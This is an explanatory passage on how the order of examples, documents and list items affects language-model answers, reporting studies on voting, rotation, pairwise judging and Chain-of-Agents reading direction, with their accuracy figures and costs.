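Gao and Gao measured margins, so their results do not give a flip rate. They studied short sentences, two labels and at most twelve examples, and the brakes may work differently in larger models trained to follow instructions. Gao and Gao expected a short round of extra training on prompts with many examples to increase the brakes' effect, but it stayed about the same.

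### Voting over orders, or one example per prompt

If individual answers vary around a stable average, a system can run the same question with several random orders and take the most common answer. Random orders give every example the same chance of coming last, so recency bias favours none of them in the long run. Reversing the order once is less effective because an example in the middle stays there.

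The benefit depends on how often the model is right across all possible orders. For a question with two possible answers:

| Share of orders that give the right answer | One random order is right | A vote over three is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% |

Voting works well when only a few unusual orders change the answer. It helps little when the orders split almost evenly between answers, and it lowers accuracy on questions where most orders give the wrong answer. If 60% of orders give one answer and 40% give another, two randomly chosen orders disagree 48% of the time, and two separate votes over three orders each still disagree 46% of the time. Only a vote over every order removes the order effect, which takes 24 calls for four examples and about 1.3 trillion for fifteen.

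Lupo, Magnusson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs*, tested voting on 350 sentences about fathers from Swedish policy documents. GPT-3 gave each sentence one of six labels after reading fifteen examples, once for each of three random orders. The researchers compared its labels with those of three human coders, making 1,050 comparisons. The vote agreed with the humans in 650 of these, compared with an average of 648 for the single orders and 657 for the best one. Voting therefore took three times as many calls as a single order and gained almost nothing over the average.

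Lupo and colleagues recommend using labelled test sentences, when available, to choose the best order. However, they chose and scored the best order on the same 350 sentences, so its lead would probably be smaller on new ones. The three orders also had similar scores, which left little for voting to correct. A task in which order affects scores more would be a better test of voting.

Another approach avoids ordering the examples at all. *Order Matters* (2024) describes a method from Zhang and colleagues that turns one prompt with *n* examples into *n* parallel prompts with one example each. If the system combines the results in a way that ignores order, such as averaging the label probabilities, the output is permutation invariant.

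For *n* examples of *e* tokens each and a question of *u* tokens, the costs are:

| Method | Model calls | Tokens processed | With *n* = 12, *e* = 50, *u* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1 | *ne* + *u* | 630 |
| Vote over *m* orders | *m* | *m*(*ne* + *u*) | 1,890 for three orders |
| One example per prompt | *n* | *n*(*e* + *u*) | 960 |

Splitting the examples across calls repeats the question but not the examples, so it can process fewer tokens than even a vote among a few calls. The calls can run at the same time, which limits the delay. Long instructions add tokens to both methods because every call must include them.

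But a model that sees only one example at a time cannot compare examples, and a single example can mislead it. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 often repeated the label of the one example in its prompt. On a task with fourteen topics, its average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. Averaging over a balanced set of examples might cancel these biases, but the model still could not compare the examples.

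Gao and Gao's results suggest another problem with simply averaging one-example answers, which would probably work badly with arbitrary labels in a model like Qwen3-4B. In that model, a signal that some label has appeared twice helps switch on the reader heads, and a prompt with one example never contains a repeated label. The model found the right label about 20% of the time with one example per label, compared with 96% with six. Accuracy should drop less with familiar labels such as "positive", whose meanings the model learned in training.

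### Finding the majority among 2,000 items

A company might give a model 2,000 customer comments and ask whether most are positive. Every comment counts equally, and reordering them can't change the right answer. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, tested fifteen models on this kind of question. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who reordered premises.)

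Each list held 1,100 items with one label and 900 with the other. The models had to work out the labels themselves. The five tasks included telling positive film comments from negative ones, names of people from names of places, and odd answers to mathematics problems from even ones. Chen and colleagues kept only items that two language models had each labeled correctly in isolation, so single items should have been easy.

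They then arranged each set of items in seven ways. The last column of the table shows what would happen to an imaginary reader that labels the first 500 items perfectly and ignores the rest:

| Order | Arrangement | Answer from the first 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random | all 2,000 shuffled | right in over 99% of shuffles |
| Majority first | 1,100 majority, 900 minority | right |
| Majority last | 900 minority, 1,100 majority | wrong |
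| Majority at the edges | 550 majority, 900 minority, 550 majority | right |
| Majority in the middle | 450 minority, 1,100 majority, 450 minority | wrong |
| Soft edges | 100 majority, 1,800 alternating, 100 majority | right |
| Soft middle | 900 alternating, 200 majority, 900 alternating | a tie, which is wrong |

The imaginary reader skips three quarters of the items but still does almost perfectly on shuffled lists, so a test with only random orders could miss the fault. Real lists are often sorted by date, product or source, which can group similar items together much as the block patterns do.

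All fifteen models had position gaps of at least 40 points. These are the results for eight of them, where an invalid run is one that produced no usable answer:

| Model | Average accuracy | Position gap (points) | Invalid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 40.0 | 1.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2% | 46.7 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.2% | 50.0 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 75.5% | 61.7 | 33.7% |
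| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.8% | 64.0 | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1% | 70.0 | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.0% | 90.0 | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 64.0% | 91.1 | 28.1% |

Models were generally most accurate when the majority came first. When it came last or in the middle, they were often less accurate than with random order, and more than half of the models did worst with the majority in the middle. In a follow-up on two of the tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was right every time with the majority first and almost never with the majority last or in the middle. Majority-first order also had an advantage in lists of only 100 items.

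Each 2,000-item list produces one answer, so the accuracy for most patterns is based on at most 30 runs per model. If a model's chance of success were 82% under every pattern, and all runs were independent, luck alone would produce an average gap of a little under 20 points. Gemini's gap was 40 points, about twice that, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 90. The exact gaps are uncertain with so few runs, but that can't explain why such large ones appeared in every model.

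Chen and colleagues excluded invalid runs from the accuracy figures, which makes some of the results less reliable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 had invalid rates of 88.9% and 95.2%, so their gaps mean little. Counting invalid runs as wrong lowers the gap for Gemma 4 26B A4B from 91.1 to 63.3 points but doesn't change the gaps for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

### What the models did with the list

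For four models, Chen and colleagues read all 222 available reasoning traces that led to a wrong answer. In 72% of these traces, the model mainly discussed consecutive items from the start of the list, typically stopping within the first 200. In one run with the soft-middle pattern, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled items 1 to 500, found that the labels alternated, and checked only the last hundred before declaring a tie. It missed the 200 extra majority items in the middle.

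Stopping early could produce an error even when the majority came first. In one run with the majority at the edges, gpt-oss-120b listed the 550 people at the start and then reached a place name. After a few more items, it treated the remaining 1,450 items as mostly places. It never mentioned the second block of people and gave the wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues also counted how many item numbers appeared in each trace. Adding up their figures for the four models gives 822 traces, of which 671 included fewer than a quarter of the item numbers, and about 70% of those runs were right. Only 30 traces included every item number, and 29 of those runs were right. This is weak evidence that complete reading solves the problem, since the 30 runs may have come from easier tasks. A trace can also leave out work the model does internally.

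Skipping items doesn't fully explain the order effect, since the traces mentioned nearly every item at 100 and 200 items, yet order still affected accuracy at 100. The researchers also measured how strongly the final answer responded to each item in three models that wrote no reasoning trace. The middle of the list generally had less influence than the ends. The start had the most influence in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, while the end did in two Gemma models. Consistent with that, the Gemma models were more accurate with the majority last than in the middle.

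Chen and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt on three models, and none removed the order effect. The first told the model to process every item and not to rely on a sample. The second suggested counting the labels in batches and adding up the totals. The third had the model write its own instructions before receiving the list. With these prompts and the original, the gaps ranged from 42.6 to 74.1 points.

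The self-written instructions lowered overall accuracy for all three models. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, all 270 sets of instructions allowed only the final answer, with no intermediate work. Batch counting seems more promising, but the whole list stayed in one prompt, and nothing forced the model to do the counts.

The output limit also discouraged complete counting. Models could write at most 20,000 tokens, or ten per item, including any reasoning. Ten tokens may be enough to label a short comment, but not to solve a mathematics problem. Chen and colleagues therefore ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B again with a limit of 100,000 tokens. Its invalid rate fell from 33.7% to 1.1%, and its gap among valid runs fell from 61.7 to 50.0 points. Accuracy on valid runs barely changed. With both the larger limit and the batch-counting prompt, the gap was still 56.7 points. So the limit explains most of this model's invalid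 runs, but not most of its order effect. The other models might respond differently to a larger limit.

### Why the gaps are so much larger than for one document

In Li and colleagues' test with one relevant document among twenty, average position gaps were only 2.2 to 8.0 points. Chen and colleagues point out that such questions depend on a small part of the input, whereas a count depends on all of it. A model that finds the relevant document can ignore the other nineteen. Even if it gives that document somewhat less weight in the middle of the list, it can still answer correctly as long as the document stands out.

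A count leaves much less room for unequal weights. Suppose a model adds up evidence from all 2,000 items but gives some positions more weight. With the majority last, the 900 minority items at the start outweigh the 1,100 majority items once their average weight is more than

1,100 ÷ 900 = 1.22 times as large.

An extra weight of 22% on early items is therefore enough to reverse the answer. The threshold is the same when the majority items are in the middle and a U-shaped bias gives the extra weight to the 900 minority items at the two ends. Because the bias favors the minority on every list with that pattern, the model can be wrong nearly every time.

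The threshold rises as the majority grows, from 1.5 for a split of 60 to 40, to 2.3 for 70 to 30, and 9 for 90 to 10. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the gaps between patterns tend to widen as the split becomes more even. The gaps also widen as the list grows. The weights alone don't predict this, but skipped items could explain it.

The two experiments differ in other ways that probably add to the contrast. Chen and colleagues used a much longer list, with 2,000 items rather than twenty short documents. They also grouped the items by label, which exposes a position bias as clearly as possible, while Li and colleagues moved only one document. Neither study ran both tests on the same models, so it is unknown how much of the difference is due to the task itself.

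Reading the list backwards would not reliably solve the problem. If the majority comes first, reversing the list puts it last, so a model biased towards the start would give two conflicting answers, which would at least be a warning. But a majority in the middle stays there when the list is reversed, so the model could give the same wrong answer twice.

For a count, a system can instead ask the model to label each item in a separate prompt and use ordinary software to add up the labels, so the order of the list has no effect. Chen and colleagues suggested dividing the work this way but did not test it. They calculated that if a model labelled each item independently with 90% accuracy, it would assign the majority label to 1,080 items on average, with a standard deviation of about 13. The result would be wrong only if that count fell to 1,000 or below, which has a probability of about one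 in a billion.

This takes 2,000 short calls, but the model still reads each item only once and the calls can run in parallel. The main overhead is repeating the instructions. Separate prompts suit this task better than they suit worked examples, because a comment's label doesn't depend on the other comments.

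## Two documents read in both orders

Two documents have only two possible orders, so a system can run the model on both orders with one extra call. Order matters most when the documents disagree, because the answer then depends on which one the model relies on.

Han and colleagues tested such disagreements with 920 yes/no health questions, each paired with one web page supporting the right answer and one contradicting it. On whether exercise can lower cholesterol, one page recommended exercise to people with poor cholesterol numbers, and the other denied that exercise lowers cholesterol directly. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters read the pages in both orders. The researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's next word, so the models answered without reasoning first.

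| Model | Accuracy, correct page first | Accuracy, misleading page first | Position gap (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 9.0 | 25.1% |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 7.2 | 16.5% |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 19.3 | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 13.7 | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 15.2 | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 2.1 | 11.4% |

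All six models were more accurate with the correct page first, though the difference was not statistically significant for Qwen3.5-9B. Average accuracy with no pages was 82.4%. Adding the two pages left it almost unchanged, at 82.5%, when the correct page came first, but lowered it to 71.4% when the misleading page came first.

Every changed answer to a yes/no question switches from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the gap and the flip rate together give the number of each. Moving the misleading page to the front turned about 22% of Phi-4's answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. The figures for Qwen3.5-9B were about 7% and 5%. That model had almost no consistent bias toward the first page, but more than one in ten of its answers depended on the order.

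A model's confidence gives little warning of this. On the cholesterol question, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with the correct page first and "no" with the misleading page first, each time with a probability that rounds to 100%. Han and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict confident errors from the model's uncertainty and the content of the texts. They combined its output with the model's confidence to decide which questions the model should answer. When the misleading page came first and the model answered about half of the questions, its accuracy on those questions was 10.4 points higher than with confidence alone. But they trained a separate classifier for each arrangement of the pages, and in a working system the position of the misleading page is unknown.

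### Evidence for and against a defendant

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite preference in a legal experiment. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts, each with one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. The models rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty) in 720 independent trials per model. In about half of the trials, they also gave an interim rating after the first part. The comparison group came from an earlier experiment with judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople.

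| Final guilt rating | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, after an interim rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, after an interim rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, after an interim rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

The document read last had more influence on both the models and people. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. The software drew a case at random for each trial, so the raw averages partly reflect which cases came up. But the order effect remained significant in both models after the researchers adjusted for this.

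The interim rating made the order effect larger in all three groups. The notes a model writes during sequential reading might have a similar effect. Bessis and colleagues suggest that a model may anchor on its own earlier output, but they did not test whether an interim question unrelated to guilt would have the same effect.

They also tried three changes to the instructions. Telling the model to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 rating points. Telling it to be ready to justify its rating increased GPT-5.2's order effect by 0.39 points. The third change gave the model the role of a legal expert. None of the three removed the effect from either model.

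Other experiments with conflicting evidence also found order effects in different directions. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports a primacy effect, with models less likely to abandon a belief when the evidence confirming it came first. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports a recency effect, with models generally doing better when the most up-to-date source came later in the prompt. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), the size of the effect varied widely between models and was generally smaller for reasoning models. These experiments used different models, texts and questions, so it is unclear why their results differ. A developer could measure which position a particular model favours, but not use that measurement to tell which of two conflicting documents the model should favour.

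### Asking twice

The usual remedy is to ask the question in both orders and combine the answers. It is common in pairwise ranking, where a model sorts search results by comparing two at a time. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, asked a model which of two passages was more relevant to a query, then swapped the passages and asked again. If both answers favoured the same passage, it won the comparison. Otherwise the comparison was a tie. In the most thorough version, the model compares every pair, and each passage scores

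score = number of wins + ½ × number of ties.

For 100 passages, this takes 4,950 comparisons and 9,900 model calls. Qin and colleagues reversed the search system's list to test the effect of the starting order. The model Flan-UL2's score went from 72.42 to 72.40 on NDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality that rewards relevant passages near the top of the list and has a maximum of 100. When GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked many passages in one prompt instead, reversing the list cut its score from 65.80 to 32.77.

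A tie does little harm in this kind of ranking because each passage takes part in 99 comparisons. It is more of a problem for a single question with two possible answers, because there are only two votes, which either agree or tie. If the system breaks ties at random, its expected accuracy equals the average of its accuracies in the two orders.

In the biomedical results, for example, Phi-4 gave the same answer in both orders on about 75% of the questions, and about 83% of those answers were right. Tossing a coin for the rest would make its overall accuracy 75%, the same as reading each pair once in a random order. But the second reading identifies the quarter of the questions where the answer depends on the order, and a system could pass those questions to a person or a stronger model. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since Phi-4 was wrong in both orders on about 12% of the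 questions.

### Averaging instead of voting

A vote discards the model's confidence. Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-RankFusion*, kept it by averaging log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. Suppose the model's preference for passage 1 over passage 2, apart from any position bias, is *s*, and standing first adds *b* to a passage's log-odds. Then

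log-odds for passage 1 when it comes first = *s* + *b*

log-odds for passage 1 when it comes second = *s* − *b*

average = *s*.

With *s* = 0.5 and *b* = 2, the log-odds for passage 1 are 2.5 when it comes first and −1.5 when it comes second. The model picks whichever passage comes first, so a vote across the two orders is a tie. The average of the log-odds is 0.5, which gives passage 1 a probability of 62%.

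Replacing ties with this average improved the ranking scores of all seven models that Zeng and colleagues tested, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. It takes no more model calls than the tie rule, but it needs the probabilities, which some commercial providers don't supply. The average corrects for bias in either direction, so the developer doesn't need to know which passage a model favours. Mixtral-8x7B strongly favoured the first passage, while Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B favoured the second.

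A system can also average the probabilities. In the example, the probabilities for passage 1 are 92% and 18%, which average to 55%. With two possible answers, both kinds of average always pick the one that the model gave with more confidence, but they differ in how confident the combined answer is. With three or more possible answers, they can pick different ones.

The more confident answer can still be wrong. On the cholesterol question, Qwen3-8B's log-odds were 9.44 for "yes" in one order and 14.00 for "no" in the other. The average probability of "yes" rounds to 50.0%, but the average log-odds are 2.28 in favour of "no", which gives the wrong answer a probability of 91%. If position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, averaging has removed the preference for the first page, and the remaining 2.28 reflects the greater weight the model gives to the misleading page.

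The method of combining the two orders matters more when a judge (a language model that decides which of two answers is better) can also declare a tie. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested judges with three possible verdicts: better, equal and worse. Pooling the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict scored 73.1 and 78.1 in two sets of results, compared with 56.7 and 57.5 for choosing a verdict in each order and then combining the two.

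### Whether current models still need a second order

The verdicts of older and smaller judges often depend on the order of the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often verdicts on 1,120 pairs of answers were inconsistent after the two answers were swapped. The rate was 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B.

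Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reversed the order within each of 439 pairs. Five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdicts, but all eight typed decision models did. Typed decision models, most of them adapted from language models, return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. The language models wrote a short explanation before each verdict, which may have helped, as reasoning did in the tests with one relevant document among twenty. Typed decision models cost about 37 times less, so asking one in both orders is still about 18 times cheaper than asking a language model once.

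Some recent language models are less stable. *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong preference for the second position when Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries. The order affected the model's verdict in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such order-dependent comparisons and a much weaker preference for the second position.

A second call may still be useful when a judge's average position preference is small. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured position bias with pairs of identical answers and found almost none in five judges. Asking in both orders and declaring a tie on disagreement raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human verdicts by 4.7 points, although the gain was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Identical answers are an easy test, because a judge only has to notice that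 they are the same. The human verdicts also included ties, which a rule that produces more ties can match, but on a task where one answer is always better, every tie would be an error.

If even two calls are too slow, a system can deliberately choose one order. Wu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025; not the Wu and colleagues who studied attention layers) did this for two internal search systems at the bank Capital One in *LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking*. They always showed the model the lower-ranked passage first, assuming that the model tends to favour the first passage. That preference then works against the search system's ranking instead of reinforcing it. Dropping the second order cut the time per query from 2.23 to 1.11 seconds, and the share of queries with the right document near the top was unchanged to two decimal places.

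That result comes from reranking only five documents per query with one small model, FLAN-T5-XL. The same arrangement strengthens the search system's ranking if a model favours the second position, as Zeng and colleagues found to a slight degree in the larger FLAN-T5-XXL. A single order also can't show which verdicts would change after a swap. Choosing the order at random takes no more computation and favours neither position over many comparisons. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a study of judges that score answers against a rubric, describes random shuffling as sufficient when the goal is only a better overall correlation. Individual verdicts would still depend on which order was drawn.

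### What reversal cancels in a longer list

With more than two documents, reading forwards and backwards covers only part of the possible orders. A simple model, worked out here from first principles and not taken from any of the studies, shows which position biases the two readings cancel. Suppose that the item in position *i* of *K* receives a weight *w*(*i*) that depends only on its position, and that the weights add up to 1. In the backward reading, the same item stands in position *K* + 1 − *i*. Averaging the two readings gives it a weight of

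(*w*(*i*) + *w*(*K* + 1 − *i*)) ÷ 2.

For five items, three different biases give these results:

| Bias | Weights in one reading | Average of both readings |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Symmetric U | 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 |
| Lopsided U | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 |

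Adding a backward reading cancels any difference between a position and its mirror image, but not a difference between the ends and the middle. The symmetric U therefore stays the same despite twice the compute, and the lopsided U becomes symmetric.

Even a bias that only favours early items can leave a dip in the middle after averaging the two orders. Averaging removes the steady decline because its weights fall by the same amount, 0.05, at each step. In the earlier example of causal attention with two layers, the three items have shares of 61%, 28% and 11%, so the first step is larger than the second. Averaging these shares with their reverse gives 36%, 28% and 36%, which still leaves the middle item with less than a third.

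When two documents are read in both orders, each appears once in each position, so its average weight is (*w*(1) + *w*(2)) ÷ 2 = 0.5 whatever the bias. Reversal works better for a pair than for any longer list because a pair has no middle position. In this weighting model, equal weights remove the effect of position but don't ensure that the language model relies on the right document.

### Rotations, and effects between documents

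Each item has to appear in every position for middle items to be treated fairly. Rotation does this by repeatedly moving the first item to the end. Five items give the orders 12345, 23451, 34512, 45123 and 51234, so every item holds each position once. Each item's average weight is then the sum of the position weights divided by five, which is 0.20 for any bias in the model above.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, proved the corresponding result for the probabilities of answer options. They assume that position ℓ adds a fixed amount δ(ℓ) to the probability of whatever option stands there. The probabilities add up to 1 in every order, so the added amounts must sum to zero. Across *K* rotations, each option collects every δ once, and the average is

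*p* + (δ(1) + … + δ(*K*)) ÷ *K* = *p*,

its probability without position bias. With *K* = 2, rotation is the ordinary swap. A fixed addition can only be an approximation, since an option at 98% has no room for another five points. Zeng and colleagues avoid that limit by adding the bias to the log-odds.

Rotation also assumes that an item's weight doesn't depend on its neighbours. This can fail more easily for documents than for answer options, because one document may rebut another or explain a name in it. For example, among three documents A, B and C, B might rebut A and be most persuasive right after it. In the rotations ABC, BCA and CAB, B comes directly after A twice. In the rotations ACB, CBA and BAC, it never does. The two sets could lead to different answers even though each document appears once in every position in both.

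Removing every such effect requires averaging over all *K*! orders, which may take far too much computation, as *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) notes. For multiple-choice questions, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) uses rotation as a practical substitute. It reports similar results for other sets of orders in which each option takes each place once, so interactions probably matter little there.

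Reversal and rotation correct different things. In the five rotations above, document 1 comes before document 2 four times out of five. Reading each order backwards as well makes each document come before the other equally often:

| Orders read, for five documents | Model calls | What they balance |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 1 | nothing |
| Forward and backward | 2 | which of any two documents comes first |
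| All rotations | 5 | the positions that each document holds |
| All rotations and their reversals | 10 | both of these |
| Every order | 120 | every effect of order |

Ten calls may be a reasonable compromise for a few passages that contradict each other, but the five rotations are enough when the only goal is to give each passage an equal chance of a good position.

### Why a new order costs a full reading

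The number of calls understates the extra computation a new order requires. Before a model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt, a step called prefill, and stores the results for each token in the KV cache (named for the "keys" and "values" that attention uses). If the next prompt begins with the same tokens, the software can reuse the stored results up to the first difference.

With causal attention, adding text at the end does not change the results already computed for earlier text. Swapping two documents changes the text before each of them and their distance from the start, so the software can reuse only the results for the text before the first document.

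Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens of instructions, five documents of 200 tokens each and a 20-token question at the end. The model can generate ten answers from the same document order after processing the 1,120 prompt tokens once. With ten different orders, it can reuse the saved instructions but may have to process up to 100 + 10 × 1,020 = 10,300 tokens, about nine times as many. The total is lower if some orders begin with the same document. The calls can run in parallel, so the delay may grow less than the computation.

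The loss is larger for a service that answers many questions about the same documents. With a fixed order and the question last, the service can process the documents once, store the result, and reuse it for every user. Reading in both orders requires two stored results, and reading in all five rotations requires five. Re-sorting the documents for each question can make the stored results useless.

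Pairwise ranking can avoid some of the extra computation by reusing work between prompts. When a system compares every pair of 100 passages in both orders, each passage comes first in 99 prompts. If the instructions and the query precede the passages, the software can process each first passage once and reuse the result in the other 98 prompts, where it only has to process the second passage and the end of the prompt. This cuts the number of passage tokens processed by nearly half, but the system still has to make all 9,900 calls.

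## A chain of agents that reads forwards, backwards or both

In *Chain of Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) handled texts too long for a single prompt by reading them in sequence, with each model call passing notes to the next. Their system normally reads from start to finish, but they also tried reading from the last part to the first, in random order, and in both directions.

### How the chain works

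Chain-of-Agents divides the text into chunks *c₁ … c_L* that fit the model's context window, and a worker reads each one. The workers, also called agents, are separate calls to the same model. Worker *i* receives an instruction, the question *q*, its chunk and the previous worker's message, and writes a new message:

*mᵢ* = LLM(worker instruction, *mᵢ₋₁*, *cᵢ*, *q*).

The first worker receives an empty message. The instruction asks for a summary that covers both the previous summary and the new chunk, including any evidence for answering the question. After the last chunk, a manager answers from the final message without reading the text itself:

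answer = LLM(manager instruction, *m_L*, *q*).

One test question is about the main destination of the space missions that the engineer Gary L. Bennett worked on. The first worker lists Voyager, Galileo and Ulysses in its message. The third worker adds that Ulysses explored the polar regions of the Sun, and the manager correctly answers "Sun". When the same model received only passages that resembled the question, it answered "Mars".

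Short chunks reduce the computation needed for attention. With causal attention, token *i* attends to *i* tokens, so reading *n* tokens in one prompt takes 1 + 2 + … + *n*, or about *n*²/2, operations. Reading them in chunks of *k* tokens takes about *nk*/2. For a text of 80,000 tokens and chunks of 8,000, that is 320 million operations instead of 3.2 billion. But the model also has to write ten messages before the final answer, and the workers can't run in parallel because each needs the previous message.

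Zhang and colleagues ran most of their order tests with text-bison, a Google model with an 8,000-token window. On HotpotQA, the chain scored 53.62, compared with 51.91 when the model read retrieved passages and 45.57 when it read only as much of the text as fit in its window. Two designs in which the workers ran in parallel, without passing messages, scored lower than the chain on all eight datasets.

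Position still affected the chain's scores somewhat. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with one relevant document on 500 questions, scores varied across positions by 6.13 points with a single prompt and 4.89 points with the chain. They report margins of about 2 points for both figures, so the improvement is uncertain.

### Reading from the last chunk to the first

The table shows scores for three reading orders. The task is to answer questions in the first five datasets, summarize meetings in QMSum, and predict the next line of a program in RepoBench-P. Scores run from 0 to 100, but the measures differ between tasks.

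| Dataset | Average chunks | Forward | Backward | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.35 | 53.62 | 51.83 | 56.05 |
| MuSiQue | 2.88 | 37.09 | 29.77 | 34.55 |
| NarrativeQA | 12.45 | 25.26 | 21.57 | 23.60 |
| Qasper | 1.12 | 37.17 | 36.60 | 37.42 |
| QuALITY | 1.31 | 65.42 | 62.80 | 64.60 |
| QMSum | 2.57 | 16.77 | 15.91 | 16.50 |
| RepoBench-P | 1.69 | 58.25 | 55.10 | 58.43 |

The backward pass scored lower than the forward pass on all seven datasets. If direction made no difference, one direction would score higher on all seven in only about 1 in 64 experiments. The largest drop was 7.3 points on MuSiQue, whose questions require connecting more facts than HotpotQA's.

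*PARSER* (2026) offers an explanation based on tests of other sequential readers. A model may need one fact to recognise that another is relevant. If it reads the relevant fact before the one that explains its relevance, it may ignore that fact, or note it and then drop it too early. In the Bennett example, a chain reading backwards would reach the passage about Ulysses before anything linked that mission to Bennett, so the first worker might leave the passage out.

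Cuconasu and colleagues found that reversing ranked search results gave a small advantage, but in that case reversal moved the best passages next to the question. Reversing the chunks of a document has no such benefit, and it can separate a passage from the earlier text that explains it.

The random-order scores suggest that small differences in the table are mostly noise. A text with two chunks can only be read forward or backward, so random order should score about halfway between the two. But on HotpotQA, random order beat the forward pass by 2.4 points and the backward pass by 4.2. Texts with three or more chunks can be read in other orders, but random order also scored slightly above both directions on Qasper and RepoBench-P, where most texts have one or two chunks.

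### Combining two or five passes

Zhang and colleagues then combined several complete passes over the text in two ways. In the first, another model call acts as a judge. It reads the final messages, decides which is most reliable and writes the answer. In the second, each pass produces its own answer and the majority answer is used.

| Dataset | One forward | Forward and backward, judge | Forward and backward, vote | Five forward, judge | Five forward, vote | Five random orders, judge | Five random orders, vote |
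|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 53.62 | 54.11 | 51.46 | 57.17 | 57.49 | 59.17 | 58.29 |
| MuSiQue | 37.09 | 36.97 | 34.16 | 38.82 | 40.78 | 42.37 | 39.17 |
| NarrativeQA | 25.26 | 24.47 | 21.59 | 21.58 | 25.56 | 25.47 | 26.58 |
| Qasper | 37.17 | 39.23 | 37.42 | 36.24 | 39.15 | 37.65 | 38.09 |
| QuALITY | 65.42 | 65.00 | 64.60 | 62.80 | 68.60 | 63.40 | 67.60 |
| QMSum | 16.77 | 16.41 | 9.51 | 17.06 | 8.35 | 17.81 | 8.31 |
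| RepoBench-P | 58.25 | 49.69 | 38.70 | 46.97 | 35.56 | 52.45 | 35.44 |

They conclude that all three combinations of passes can improve the chain, but the scores give little support to this for the two-direction version. With a judge, that version beat a single forward pass only on HotpotQA, by 0.5 points, and on Qasper, by 2.1 points. Direction can hardly explain the Qasper gain, because the forward and backward passes are identical when a text has only one chunk. Qasper texts average 1.12 chunks, so at most 12% of them have more than one.

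Voting between the two directions beat the forward pass only on Qasper, by 0.25 points. It averaged 41.8 over the five question datasets, close to the midpoint between the forward average of 43.7 and the backward average of 40.5. This fits the earlier point that two votes can only agree or tie. Voting did especially badly on summaries and code, probably because two long outputs rarely match exactly.

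Five passes did better on questions, but most of that gain seems to come from repetition. With voting, five forward passes averaged 46.3 and five random orders averaged 45.9. With a judge, random orders did better, at 45.6 compared with 43.3 for forward passes. The repeated forward passes used random sampling to produce different messages, while the random-order passes used the model's most deterministic setting and so varied mainly because of the order.

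The number of worker calls also differed. A NarrativeQA text takes about 12 calls in one pass, 25 in two and 62 in five. A fair test of the backward pass would compare it with a second forward pass, which this experiment doesn't do. Giving methods equal compute can change their ranking. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents do better when both kinds of system get the same number of thinking tokens, though it predicts a smaller advantage when a model uses its context poorly.

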